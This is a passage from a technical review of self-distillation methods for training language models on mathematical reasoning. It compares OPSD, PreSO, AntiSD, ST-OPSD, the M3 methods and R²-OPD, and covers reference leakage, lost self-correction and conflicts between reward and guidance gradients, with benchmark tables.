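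Yang, Xia and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 500 steps with thinking mode off. The table shows avg@12 averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The score using the best checkpoint for each benchmark comes first, followed by the score using the last checkpoint.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | OPSD, full solutions | OPSD, hints | PreSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.6 | 24.2 / 23.7 | 24.3 / 21.1 | 24.9 / 24.0 | 29.4 / 28.6 |
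| Qwen3-4B | 36.0 | 38.2 / 37.0 | 37.2 / 30.7 | 38.0 / 33.0 | 45.0 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9 | 39.5 / 38.8 | 39.0 / 21.2 | 38.8 / 26.2 | 46.9 / 46.9 |

OPSD's best scores were about the same with hints as with solutions, but its final scores were worse with solutions at every model size. This fits the view that more detailed references do more harm over time. PreSO hardly declined. With the 8B model, OPSD declined on both AIME contests under all four random seeds, while PreSO improved under all four. PreSO also improved answers written with thinking on. The 1.7B model's average in that mode rose from 54.2 to 60.0 and was still 59.2 at the end. PreSO doesn't depend on GPT-5.5. When the student wrote its own hints, the final average was 1.4 points higher, though training took about a third longer.

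On AIME 2024, the 8B model finished at 37.0 with PreSO and at 33.6 when PreSO used the whole shift instead of filtering for selected directions. OPSD with the same hints finished at 16.9. The filter therefore seems to explain only a small part of PreSO's lead over OPSD. Most of the lead seems to come from matching hidden states instead of token probabilities, or from something else the two versions of PreSO share. Replacing the hints with full solutions lowered PreSO's final score far more than removing the filter did, to 21.7, which is below the untrained model's 25.6.

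Both versions use a comparison with a blank hint, which may help limit visible leakage. A habit of mentioning the reference would recur on every problem, so a filter that keeps recurring changes would keep the habit too. But if the habit comes from a prompt that announces a hint, it should appear whether or not the hint is blank, and subtracting one hidden state from the other should remove much of it. The warm-up period lacks this protection because the student then matches the teacher's full hidden state.

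The directions make some difference. Random directions gave worse results than the leading ones, even after Yang, Xia and colleagues scaled the shifts to the same size. They also tested hints with a wrong answer and hints from other problems, matched to the correct hints in length and shift size. On related problems, the leading directions overlapped by about 0.58 with correct hints and 0.30 with either control, on a scale from 0 to 1. Students trained with the controls made smaller gains, then levelled off or declined. The hint's content mattered here, unlike the solution's content in most of the OPSD experiments.

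A shift can recur without being useful guidance. Hints that only named a concept also produced concentrated, consistent shifts, but students trained with them were weaker than students trained with hints that included a key step. Yang, Xia and colleagues acknowledge that one of the leading directions could contain information about a particular answer, and that a useful but uncommon strategy could lie outside those directions.

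## Whether an informed teacher trains out doubt and self-correction

Another explanation for why self-distilled models decline, besides leakage, is that training removes doubt and self-correction that the student needs. A teacher with the solution in its prompt gains little from checking a step or trying another approach, so it gives words such as "wait" and "maybe" a low probability. The student doesn't have the solution, and it often uses those words when it starts to look for a mistake. The apprentice in the earlier example never learned to use a voltage tester because the electrician didn't need one. But a model with a thinking mode already checks its work, and on this account OPSD trains it to stop.

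### Tokens that the reference favours or penalises

*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect with a standard quantity, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a token and the reference. PMI is the logarithm of the factor by which the reference multiplies the token's probability. It equals log P_T − log P_S, which is the weight that self-distillation with the reverse KL gives the token.

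Suppose the student has just calculated that x = 4. It gives "So" a probability of 0.4 and "Wait" a probability of 0.3, while the informed teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.03. The PMI is log 2 = +0.69 for "So" and log 0.1 = −2.30 for "Wait". If the student writes "Wait", the update discourages it more than three times as strongly as it would have encouraged "So".

In rollouts from a 4B Qwen3 model on AIME 2025, Shen, Cheng and colleagues found high PMI for words such as "Given" and "holds", and low PMI for "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively".

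Discouraging "Wait" is reasonable when a result such as x = 4 is correct, because another check wastes tokens. When the result is wrong, a teacher given the solution should make "Wait" more likely. But Qiu and Agarwal found that such a teacher often fails to detect errors, so it may discourage checking in both cases.

The name "mutual information", like Yang and colleagues' evidence interpretation, is also correct only if the predictions with and without the reference belong to one consistent probability model. In such a model, the student's probability for "Wait" is the average of the teacher's over all possible references. If half of the references lowered it from 0.3 to 0.03, the other half would have to raise it to 0.57. A teacher that gives "Wait" a low probability whichever solution it reads violates this rule. The ratio then mostly measures the effect of having a solution in the prompt,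 rather than the effect of that solution's content.

### Thinking models that get worse

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) applied OPSD to five models with thinking turned on. Each model trained on 15,000 OpenThoughts problems, with rollouts of at most 4,096 tokens. After training, each model answered every question from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 sixteen times, using up to 38,912 tokens per answer. The table shows avg@16 over the three contests.

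| Model | Before training | After OPSD | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | −1% |

Kaur and colleagues trained every model with three random seeds, and all fifteen runs ended with a lower score than the untrained model. OLMo's decline is small enough to be chance. When OLMo trained on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, its average over the puzzle and the three contests rose by 1.6 points, so OPSD doesn't harm every thinking model in every setting.

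These results don't necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues, who turned the student's thinking off during training. When Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with thinking off and tested it with thinking on, it scored 59.0, almost exactly its original score. When they trained it with thinking on, it scored 53.2.

The short training rollouts could also have taught the models to stop early. To test this, Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the same 4,096-token limit. The student scored 37.2 before training, 39.2 after training with a teacher that saw only the problem, and 35.0 when the teacher also saw the solution. The short limit therefore can't explain the whole decline.

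The loss depended on how long the models could reason at test time and on what the teacher was given. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the OPSD students matched or beat the untrained models. At 32,000 tokens and above, they did no better and usually did worse. A teacher given only the final answer caused a smaller loss than one given the full solution. Students of the full-solution teacher wrote answers about 20 per cent shorter.

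### Fewer points at which the reasoning can branch

Kaur and colleagues then looked for the cause in the teacher's predictions. They call a position a fork if the most likely token has a probability below 0.25, and a lock if that probability is above 0.65. At a fork, the reasoning could plausibly continue in several ways. On rollouts for 60 problems, giving Qwen3-4B the full solution in its prompt, with thinking enabled, lowered the median share of forks from 8.3 to 3.5 per cent and raised the share of locks from 69 to 77 per cent. The shares hardly changed for the instruction-tuned model, which doesn't think at length.

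To save memory, the researchers measured only the first 1,536 tokens of each rollout when the teacher had the full solution, but up to 3,072 otherwise. Part of the drop could therefore come from leaving out the later tokens, although the same difference in length had little effect on the instruction-tuned model.

They also scored the same rollouts with an informed and an uninformed 8B teacher. In one rollout that reached the correct answer, the informed teacher's log ratio for a "but" that began a reconsideration was −12.7, so the teacher gave it a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. In another rollout, which reached a wrong answer, the informed teacher also penalised "But wait". These passages were selected, but they show the teacher discouraging a check that the student might have needed.

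The trained students' own writing changed less. Verification words, such as "check", fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens. Backtracking words, such as "wait", fell only from 6.45 to 6.29, and hedges, such as "maybe", from 3.79 to 3.62. The students wrote far fewer of these words per answer mainly because their answers were shorter. Kaur and colleagues therefore present the suppression of forks only as a plausible explanation for the decline.

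### Correct answers without the hesitation

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis by counting uses of ten words that express uncertainty, including "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps". They chose 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between an eighth and half of the time, then had the model answer them with different material in the prompt.

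| Material in the prompt | Accuracy (per cent) | Average tokens | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its exploratory thinking | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including its thinking | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The more the prompt helped, the less uncertainty the model expressed, even after accounting for its shorter answers. To test whether this affects training, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written from the problem alone, and another on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. The first copy's AIME 2024 score fell only slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0. The second copy's score fell to 20.2, and its score on the easier MATH500 fell from 92.2 to 65.5.

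Training on correct text can therefore make a model much worse. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of expressions of doubt, because the second kind of answer was also about six times shorter and could skip steps that the solution had already supplied. An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), fine-tuned four models on their own reasoning with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. All four got worse on AIME 2024. The distilled DeepSeek model went from 15 correct answers to 9 (50 to 30 per cent), while two of the others each got only two fewer questions right.

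On-policy training showed the same pattern. Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model on DAPO's mathematics problems with SDPO, using a frozen teacher that saw the full solution. The model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40 per cent, whereas GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. SDPO ran at ten times GRPO's learning rate, but lowering the rate to match only delayed the decline. The decline was smaller when the solution shown to the teacher left out the exploratory thinking. In a separate measurement, the student and teacher disagreed 1.9 to 6.8 times as much on each uncertainty word as on the average token.

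Kim and colleagues then tried to produce the decline without an informed teacher. They ran GRPO as usual, except that each of the ten words received an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in a correct rollout. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing expressed doubt can harm a model, but weaker evidence that SDPO causes harm in this way, because penalising ten common words in correct answers could be disruptive whatever the words mean. Penalising ten equally common neutral words would have been a useful control.

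### Pushing the student away from the teacher

If the informed teacher penalises the words that the student needs, one remedy is to reverse its advice. Shen, Cheng and colleagues do this in Anti-Self-Distillation (AntiSD). They keep GRPO's advantage A and add a term that increases the Jensen–Shannon divergence between student and teacher:

token's advantage = A − λ × ½ × [log(1 + P_T/P_S) − log 2]

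With λ at its standard value of 0.5, the added term is −0.10 for "So" in the earlier example and +0.15 for "Wait". In the group with two successes in eight, "Wait" would get a total of +1.88 in a correct rollout and −0.43 in a wrong one. The bonus for a token the teacher disfavours can't exceed 0.17, which prevents a few extreme tokens from dominating the update, but the penalty for a token the teacher favours has no limit.

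A student that moves towards its teacher can stop when the two match, but a student that moves away has no natural stopping point. AntiSD therefore includes a switch, based on the entropy of the teacher's predictions:

1. Train with GRPO alone for five steps and record the teacher's median entropy.
2. Turn on the added term.
3. Turn it off whenever the median entropy falls below 93 per cent of the recorded value, and turn it on again once the entropy has recovered fully.

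Without the switch, two Qwen3 models learned faster at first, then collapsed at about step 90. An Olmo model trained for all 200 steps without the switch and did slightly better than with it. Lowering the threshold to 90 per cent cut the 4B model's average from 62.8 to 54.5 but made no difference to the 8B model.

The table shows each method's best average over AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, HMMT 2025 and MinervaMath (a set of science and mathematics questions). Ordinary self-distillation here also includes GRPO's advantage.

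| Model | Before training | GRPO | Ordinary self-distillation | AntiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 45.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7 | 57.4 | 30.6 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.5 | 59.1 | 34.5 | 66.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.4 | 43.0 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 62.0 | 64.1 | 62.6 | 66.2 |

AntiSD also reached GRPO's best average in a tenth to a half of the steps. If the reversed sign explains these gains, OPSD and SDPO would be training the student in the wrong direction on some of the most important tokens, at least in mathematics. RLSD would be safer because the reward still sets its signs, but in a correct rollout it would give more credit to "So" and less to "Wait", when it should do the opposite. SC-GRPO fits the result better because its extra credit doesn't depend on whether the teacher raises or lowers the token's probability.

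The experiments don't establish that the sign is responsible, because ordinary self-distillation differed from AntiSD in its divergence as well as its sign. When Shen, Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign but kept the reverse KL, the 4B model scored 49.5, below GRPO. For the 8B model, they report the same five scores for this version as for ordinary self-distillation, which suggests a copying error. They also tried multiplying GRPO's advantage by the reversed signal instead of adding the two. This beat GRPO by 5.2 points at 4B but trailed it by 1.7 at 8B.

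The prompt could also mislead the teacher. It shows a correct solution under the heading "Your previous attempt", followed by a verdict on the student's rollout. If the student failed, the correct solution is therefore followed by "Your answer is incorrect", and the teacher could easily treat the correct answer as wrong. Moving the student away from a misinformed teacher might help for reasons unrelated to doubt, and moving it towards one would do unusual harm.

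The size of the gains may also depend on the models' starting point. Qwen3-8B began at 25.5 on AIME 2024, about what it scores with thinking off. Rewarding "Wait" in such a model may restore its long reasoning sooner than GRPO would. That can't be the whole explanation, because the trained model averaged 68.7 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, while the untrained model averages about 63 with thinking on. But AntiSD's lead over GRPO was only 2.1 points for Olmo-3-7B-Think, the one model that already reasoned at length.

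### Whether shorter reasoning is a saving

Models can also hesitate too much. Cai and colleagues' best Sudoku result came from a teacher that penalized repeated checks beginning with "but" or "wait". When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with thinking on, GRPO reduced the model's uncertainty words while its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 stayed roughly level, so some of those words were evidently unnecessary. SDPO removed more of them, and the scores fell. On science and coding questions, however, Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO made answers shorter and more accurate.

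If a student has only stopped wasting tokens, it should be as accurate as the original model when both have enough room to finish. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, the average answer length fell from 19,395 to 15,391 tokens, and accuracy fell by an average of 4.5 points across the five models. Shorter answers help under an 8,000-token limit because more of them finish, but with a generous limit the student fails on questions that the original model would have solved by continuing.

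Much of that loss is in how reliably the student solves questions. Showing the 8B teacher the solution lowered the student's accuracy by 4.2 points, but the student still solved 61 of the 90 questions at least once in sixteen attempts, compared with 62 when the teacher saw only the problem.

Kim and colleagues propose that doubt is more useful when problems are more varied. Their chemistry dataset has 2,400 questions but only six main types, so a model can learn a reliable procedure for each and rarely needs to reconsider. To test the idea, they trained Qwen3-8B with thinking off on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores while making answers as much as eight times shorter. With 512, shortening answers further left its training score below GRPO's. Scores on AIME 2024 and MATH500 fell most with the smallest training sets. The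 brevity that worked on familiar problems therefore hurt performance on new ones. Smaller sets also repeated each problem more often, so variety may not be the only cause.

### Telling lost doubt from leakage

The two accounts predict different effects. Leakage should make the student cite or assume things it can't see. Losing doubt should make its answers shorter, with fewer checks, and should hurt performance most when the token limit allows a long search. Kaur and colleagues' results at different token limits fit the second prediction better, although a longer answer also gives the student more chances to cite a reference it can't see.

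A student can learn to express less doubt, just as it can learn to mention a reference, without the accumulating deviations in Yang and colleagues' account of leakage. If every reference solution makes the teacher less likely to write "Wait", the best possible student is also less likely to write it, and larger batches or several references per problem would not prevent this.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, measured both symptoms in the same runs and tried to correct each one separately. Their method, ST-OPSD, changes the teacher's hidden states while it scores a rollout, subtracting a direction associated with citing the reference and adding one associated with reconsidering. The student trains on the resulting predictions, but its own hidden states are not steered. The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with thinking on. Citations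 are the share of answers that contain a phrase such as "the provided solution". Some of the listed phrases, such as "the user said", don't necessarily refer to a reference solution, so untrained models also have nonzero citation rates.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hesitation words per 1,000 tokens | Answers with citations (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 59.4 | 13.7 | 13.6 |
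| Qwen3-4B | OPSD | 52.5 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | ST-OPSD | 61.1 | 15.0 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 65.3 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | OPSD | 58.9 | 13.6 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | ST-OPSD | 66.1 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | Untrained | 63.9 | 12.6 | 20.6 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | OPSD | 60.6 | 12.4 | 32.2 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | ST-OPSD | 63.3 | 13.9 | 13.3 |

Under OPSD, citations rose sharply in both Qwen models while the rate of hesitation words barely changed. This suggests leakage, but the student may also be checking its work less. A shorter answer can contain fewer checks at the same rate per 1,000 tokens, and a student can write "wait" and then consult an imaginary solution instead of rechecking its work.

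Testing the corrections separately suggests that both problems matter. With Qwen3-4B, using either direction alone improved on OPSD but left the student below the untrained model, while using both raised it slightly above the untrained model. A random direction of the same size didn't help this model. Instructing the teacher to double-check its work and not mention the example made the student worse than ordinary OPSD did.

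The two corrections aren't fully independent, however. Chen and colleagues took passages that follow words such as "wait" and derived the citation direction by comparing those that consult the reference with those that don't. Subtracting the citation direction may therefore also improve the student's checks. For runs that used only one direction, they report only accuracy, so it isn't clear whether each direction changed only the behaviour it was meant to change.

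Giving the teacher another problem's solution would better separate the two explanations, because the teacher would have a document to cite but wouldn't know the answer. If lost doubt causes the decline, a student trained with thinking on should still search at length and keep most of its accuracy under this teacher. If the habit of citing causes it, the student should decline anyway. Adhinarta and colleagues' 8B students provide only weak evidence, because they were trained with thinking off. They wrote longer answers when the teacher had the wrong solution, but were no more accurate with thinking off.

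## What happens when the two losses are added together

An informed teacher may train a student to cite a solution it can't see or to stop checking its work, but a verifier still penalises the wrong answers that result. A developer could therefore hope to train on both signals at once, keeping the teacher's detail while the reward corrects its faults. The simplest way to do this is to add the two losses:

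total loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × guidance loss

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the guidance. In the earlier example, the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the informed teacher gives it 0.5. In a wrong rollout from the group with two successes in eight, the token's weight was −0.58 from the reward and +0.92 from the teacher. With α at 0.5, the total is +0.17, so training makes the token more likely even though the rollout is wrong.

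Making the token more likely may be right if it belongs to a sound step, but the sum doesn't depend on whether it does. If four of the eight rollouts had succeeded instead of two, the reward's weight on the same token would be −1 and the total would be −0.04. The token would then become less likely, even though the rollout and the teacher's weight on the token were unchanged. The sum combines a number that depends on how the other rollouts did with one that depends on the teacher's prompt, and no single α makes the two comparable at every token.

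### When the guidance loss rises although training minimises it

In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this sum with GRPO as the reward loss and a version of OPSD as the guidance loss. In their main experiments, they trained four models of 1 to 1.8 billion parameters on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school arithmetic problems, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

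Each loss has a gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Write κ for the length of the reward's gradient divided by the length of the guidance's gradient, and φ for the angle between them. If cos φ is positive, a step that lowers one loss also tends to lower the other. If it is negative, the two oppose each other. A small step on the sum changes the guidance loss in proportion to

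−[α + (1 − α) × κ × cos φ]

The first term is the progress from the guidance's own share of the step, and the second is the side effect of the reward's share. The guidance loss therefore rises, even though training is minimising it, when

cos φ < −α / ((1 − α) × κ)

With α at 0.5 and κ at 100, the threshold for cos φ is −0.01, or an angle of 90.6 degrees. If cos φ is −0.02, the guidance's share of the step lowers the guidance loss by 0.5 units, but the reward's share raises it by 1, so the guidance loss goes up. The guidance's effect on the reward loss is negligible compared with the reward's own effect, because the reward's gradient is a hundred times longer.

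Jiang and colleagues measured much larger ratios, with the average κ ranging from 1,423 to 12,705 across the twelve combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K it was about 3,400, which puts the threshold at −0.0003. The average cosine in their Qwen measurements was −0.009, well below that threshold, and the guidance loss did rise during training. They call this magnitude drowning.

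The size of κ depends partly on how the guidance loss is defined. The loss caps the Jensen–Shannon divergence at 0.05 per position, and a position above the cap contributes no gradient. In the DemoPSD experiments, a few per cent of tokens had divergences above 0.25. The reference matters most at these tokens, but they would contribute no gradient under a cap of 0.05. The scale of the loss also affects κ, since multiplying the guidance loss by 100 would divide κ by 100. The measured ratios therefore apply to this pair of losses and don't establish that rewards generally outweigh a teacher's guidance.

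### Conflict at single tokens

The overall angle between the two gradients can hide disagreements that cancel out, so Jiang and colleagues also compared the gradients at each position. They counted a conflict wherever the two pointed in opposing directions. This happened at 37 to 46 per cent of positions, depending on the model and dataset, with an average of about 41 per cent.

That rate is less surprising than it sounds, because two unrelated signals would oppose each other about half the time. Many of the conflicts are also tiny. In 30 correct rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B, 61 per cent of tokens had scores close to zero, 29 per cent showed a clear conflict and 10 per cent showed a clear agreement.

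Jiang and colleagues then made one update and measured how it changed the probabilities of the tokens in those rollouts. As they had predicted, the combined loss made tokens more likely where the signals agreed and slightly less likely where they conflicted. But on the conflicting tokens, guidance alone raised the average log-probability by 0.00003, and GRPO alone raised it by 0.00073. Adding half of each should have raised it by 0.00038, whereas the combined loss lowered it by 0.00024. Opposition between the two signals can't explain this drop, because each raised the average when applied alone.

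Across 208 whole rollouts from Qwen3-0.6B, the cosine between the gradients of the two losses averaged +0.14 for wrong rollouts and −0.11 for correct ones. The teacher's update tended to make the student's text less likely in both cases, while the reward does so only when the answer is wrong. If those two averages stayed fixed, the overall average would turn negative once the student's accuracy passed 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56 per cent.

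On this account, adding the losses should work best while the student mostly fails and become counterproductive as it improves. That fits SRPO's finding that the teacher is more useful on wrong rollouts, and RetireOPD's finding that students do better when teacher guidance stops partway through training. However, the measurement behind this account comes from one very small model.

### Collapse with and without a teacher

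Jiang and colleagues count a 500-step run as collapsed if the reward stays below 0.05 for ten steps in a row. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, SDPO collapsed at step 50 and the plain sum at step 221. In the plain-sum run, κ passed 5,000 about twenty steps before the collapse.

The teacher's updates at conflicting tokens may gradually weaken the patterns that had led to success. The rollouts for a problem can then become more alike and earn the same reward, so GRPO's advantages fall to zero. If the rollouts all fail, the reward gives the student no signal to help it recover.

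However, RLSD also collapsed, at step 362. GRPO alone collapsed at step 412, even though it has no teacher whose guidance could conflict with the reward. The table shows the average training reward over the last 50 of 500 steps for Qwen3-1.7B. An asterisk marks runs that collapsed. Jiang and colleagues propose M3-Select and M3-Soft as remedies.

| Training problems | GRPO alone | Plain sum | M3-Select | M3-Soft |
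|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.003* | 0.000* | 0.809 | 0.866 |
| MATH | 0.018* | 0.448 | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| SVAMP | 0.900 | 0.170* | 0.943 | 0.950 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.773 | 0.765 | 0.282 | 0.667 |

GRPO alone and the plain sum each collapsed on two of the four datasets. On MATH, adding the teacher seems to have prevented a collapse. The pattern was similar in shorter runs with Llama-3.2-1B, which had the highest ratios (7,690 on GSM8K and 12,705 on SVAMP). The plain sum ended with rewards of 0.031 on GSM8K and 0.000 on SVAMP, while GRPO alone ended with 0.000 and 0.072. When Jiang and colleagues also considered lower learning rates and earlier checkpoints, GRPO reached 55.2 per cent accuracy on GSM8K with the same model. The standard learning rate was probably too high for the reward loss, and a large κ may result from that instability rather than cause it.

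Over shorter runs, the plain sum can also clearly outperform the reward alone. InternLM2.5-1.8B reached 49.2 per cent on GSM8K with the sum and 40.4 with GRPO.

### The M3 remedies

One way to keep the reward from overwhelming the guidance is to raise α until the two weighted gradients have the same length. At a κ of 3,400, this would leave the reward with a weight of 0.03 per cent, which nearly turns it off. Jiang and colleagues tried GradNorm, an existing method that balances gradients in this way. With InternLM, it reached a lower training reward than either GRPO or the plain sum. PCGrad, another existing method, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. This shortens both gradients by the same factor, so κ stays the same.

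The M3 methods first rescale the two signals at each token. Each loss pushes the token's logits up or down, and M3 gives both pushes the same length before converting them into a parameter update. It then chooses how much weight the teacher gets at that token:

- M3-Select gives the teacher a fixed weight where the signals agree and no weight where they conflict.
- M3-Soft uses the weight α_max × σ(β × cos φ_n), where φ_n is the angle between the signals at token n, σ is the logistic function and β controls how sharply the weight depends on agreement.
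- M3-EG takes a temporary step towards the teacher, measures the reward's gradient there, then applies that gradient from the original parameters. The teacher affects where training measures the reward's gradient, but its own gradient never enters the final update.

M3-Soft matched or beat the best method from outside the M3 family in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. But Jiang and colleagues chose checkpoints and settings by accuracy on the test questions, and they tried additional settings for M3-Soft. With InternLM on SVAMP, M3-Soft's headline score was 77.7 per cent, four points above RLSD, but its average over three seeds was 73.6, about the same as RLSD's 73.7. The advantage was more robust with Qwen2.5-1.5B on SVAMP, where M3-Soft averaged 88.4 over three seeds and RLSD scored 86.0.

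The best evidence for M3 is therefore that it stayed stable in long runs, including on GSM8K with two other models on which GRPO and the plain sum collapsed. M3-Select was also stable, but dropping the teacher at every conflict can greatly reduce accuracy. With Qwen3-1.7B on ARC-Challenge, it scored 27.5 per cent, compared with 80.7 per cent for M3-Soft.

It is less clear that M3 works by resolving conflicts. In one comparison on GSM8K, the best version of M3-Soft had β at 0.5 and α_max at 0.5. The teacher's weight was 0.31 at a token with complete agreement and 0.19 at one with complete conflict, so the gate made only a moderate difference. In the robust Qwen2.5 result, β was 0.1 and α_max was 0.001, which kept the weight between 0.00048 and 0.00053, so the teacher's share was about 0.05 per cent at every token. With the plain sum, the κ of 2,234 for that model and dataset means that the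 guidance contributes about 0.04 per cent of the total gradient length. The two shares aren't exactly comparable, because equal pushes on the logits can produce gradients of different lengths. Still, M3-Soft succeeded while giving the teacher roughly the share that Jiang and colleagues regard as drowned out.

The rescaling also changes the reward signal. In the group with two successes in eight, GRPO's weights of +1.73 and −0.58 would produce pushes of the same length after rescaling. The rescaling alone might make training more stable, but none of the tables includes a GRPO run with the same rescaling and no teacher.

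### Why either signal can seem to take over

Jiang and colleagues find that the reward overwhelms the guidance, whereas Yang and colleagues believe that harmful parts of the guidance eventually dominate training. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, adding OPSD's loss to GRPO's gave a lower average than GRPO alone. The two findings may be compatible, but the following explanations are inferences that neither group tested.

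The first concerns the size of the reward's pull on a single step. Along the teacher's direction, that pull has a relative size of κ × cos φ. If the average cosine of −0.009 held elsewhere, then with α at 0.5 the reward would raise the guidance loss only where κ exceeded about 110. Jiang and colleagues' ratios were far above that threshold. A mixture with a larger cap, a heavier weight on the guidance or a teacher that disagrees more could easily have a ratio below the threshold, and its guidance loss would then keep falling.

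A small push can also outweigh a larger one if it always points the same way. Suppose the reward moves the logit of "Wait" by 10 units per step, up or down at random depending on which rollouts happened to succeed, while the teacher lowers it by 1 unit every time. After 100 steps, the reward's moves typically add up to about 100 units in either direction, and the teacher's add up to 100 units downwards. After 400 steps, the totals are about 200 and 400. Measuring κ on single steps would miss this effect. The effect would also differ from the process Yang and colleagues describe, in which the harmful parts of the guidance average to zero. But if "Wait" helps the student succeed, the reward should also push its logit upwards with some consistency.

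When a group's rollouts are all wrong or all correct, the reward has no gradient, so only the guidance updates the student. In Cai and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, more than half of the groups had no correct rollout at the start. A student that solves each problem 90 per cent of the time gets all eight rollouts right in 43 per cent of groups. Jiang and colleagues averaged κ only over steps on which the reward had a gradient, so their figures leave out the steps where the guidance acted alone. Guidance may be especially harmful in all-correct groups, because the student has little to learn from them and the teacher tends to make the student's successful text less likely.

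### Letting the outcome adjust the teacher's corrections

RLSD keeps the reward's sign and uses the teacher to adjust the size of the update. R²-OPD, which Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, instead keeps the sign of the teacher's correction at every token and uses the verifier's result to adjust the correction's size.

Xu and colleagues argue that a token the teacher prefers may be a bad choice for the student, because the student has to finish the solution by itself. Suppose a student starts by factoring half the time and by expanding the other half. It succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts after factoring and 60 per cent after expanding, or 40 per cent overall. Now suppose a teacher that is good at factoring starts that way 90 per cent of the time. If the student matches that rate but gets no better at the steps that follow,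 its success rate falls to 24 per cent. They prove that moving the student slightly towards the teacher lowers expected reward whenever the teacher tends to prefer tokens from which the student is less likely to succeed.

For each token, R²-OPD starts with the usual log ratio, log(P_T/P_S), then does the following:

1. Set z to +1 if the rollout is correct and −1 if it is wrong.
2. Multiply the log ratio by σ(β × z × log ratio / m), where m is the median size of the log ratios in that rollout.
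3. Rescale the results so that their sizes add up to the same total as before.

Suppose a wrong rollout contains two tokens with log ratios of +0.92 and −1.39, and set both β and m to 1. The multipliers are 0.29 and 0.80, and after rescaling the corrections become +0.44 and −1.86. The teacher's signal still pushes the first token's probability up, but less than before, and it pushes the second token's probability down more. In a correct rollout, the shift would go the other way.

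The teacher in these experiments was a 4B Qwen3 model already trained with GRPO, and it received only the problem as input. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's corrections alone | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Plain sum with GRPO | 43.8 | 49.6 |
| R²-OPD | 46.2 | 50.8 |

The 1.7B scores are averages over three seeds, and the 4B scores come from single runs. The plain sum did slightly better than the teacher alone at both sizes, so adding the losses isn't harmful in itself. R²-OPD did better than the plain sum. For the 1.7B student, it also beat OPDVR, a method that discards corrections that disagree with the outcome, by 1.2 points. Adding GRPO to R²-OPD gained a further 0.8 points on three of the benchmarks.

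Xu and colleagues also ran a kind of control that RLSD's main experiments lacked. Shuffling the outcomes among rollouts lowered the average on three benchmarks by 1.7 points, and reversing them lowered it by 3.8. These are single runs, but the order is what we would expect if the outcomes provided useful information.

However, the gate is surprisingly weak. In practice β was 0.001, so a correction ten times the median would get a multiplier between 0.4975 and 0.5025. The gate has a large effect only on corrections hundreds or thousands of times the median. Such corrections could exist if the student and teacher almost agree on most tokens. The method would then mainly change a few extreme corrections. These may also be where an informed teacher does the most damage, but Xu and colleagues didn't test such a teacher.

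### How developers combine the signals

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes a similar sum in the training of a model with 309 billion parameters. The developers first used reinforcement learning to train separate teachers for areas such as mathematics, coding and search. The student then wrote its own rollouts, and the teacher for the relevant area scored each token. By default, the weight on a token was

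log(P_T / P_S) + α × advantage from the outcome

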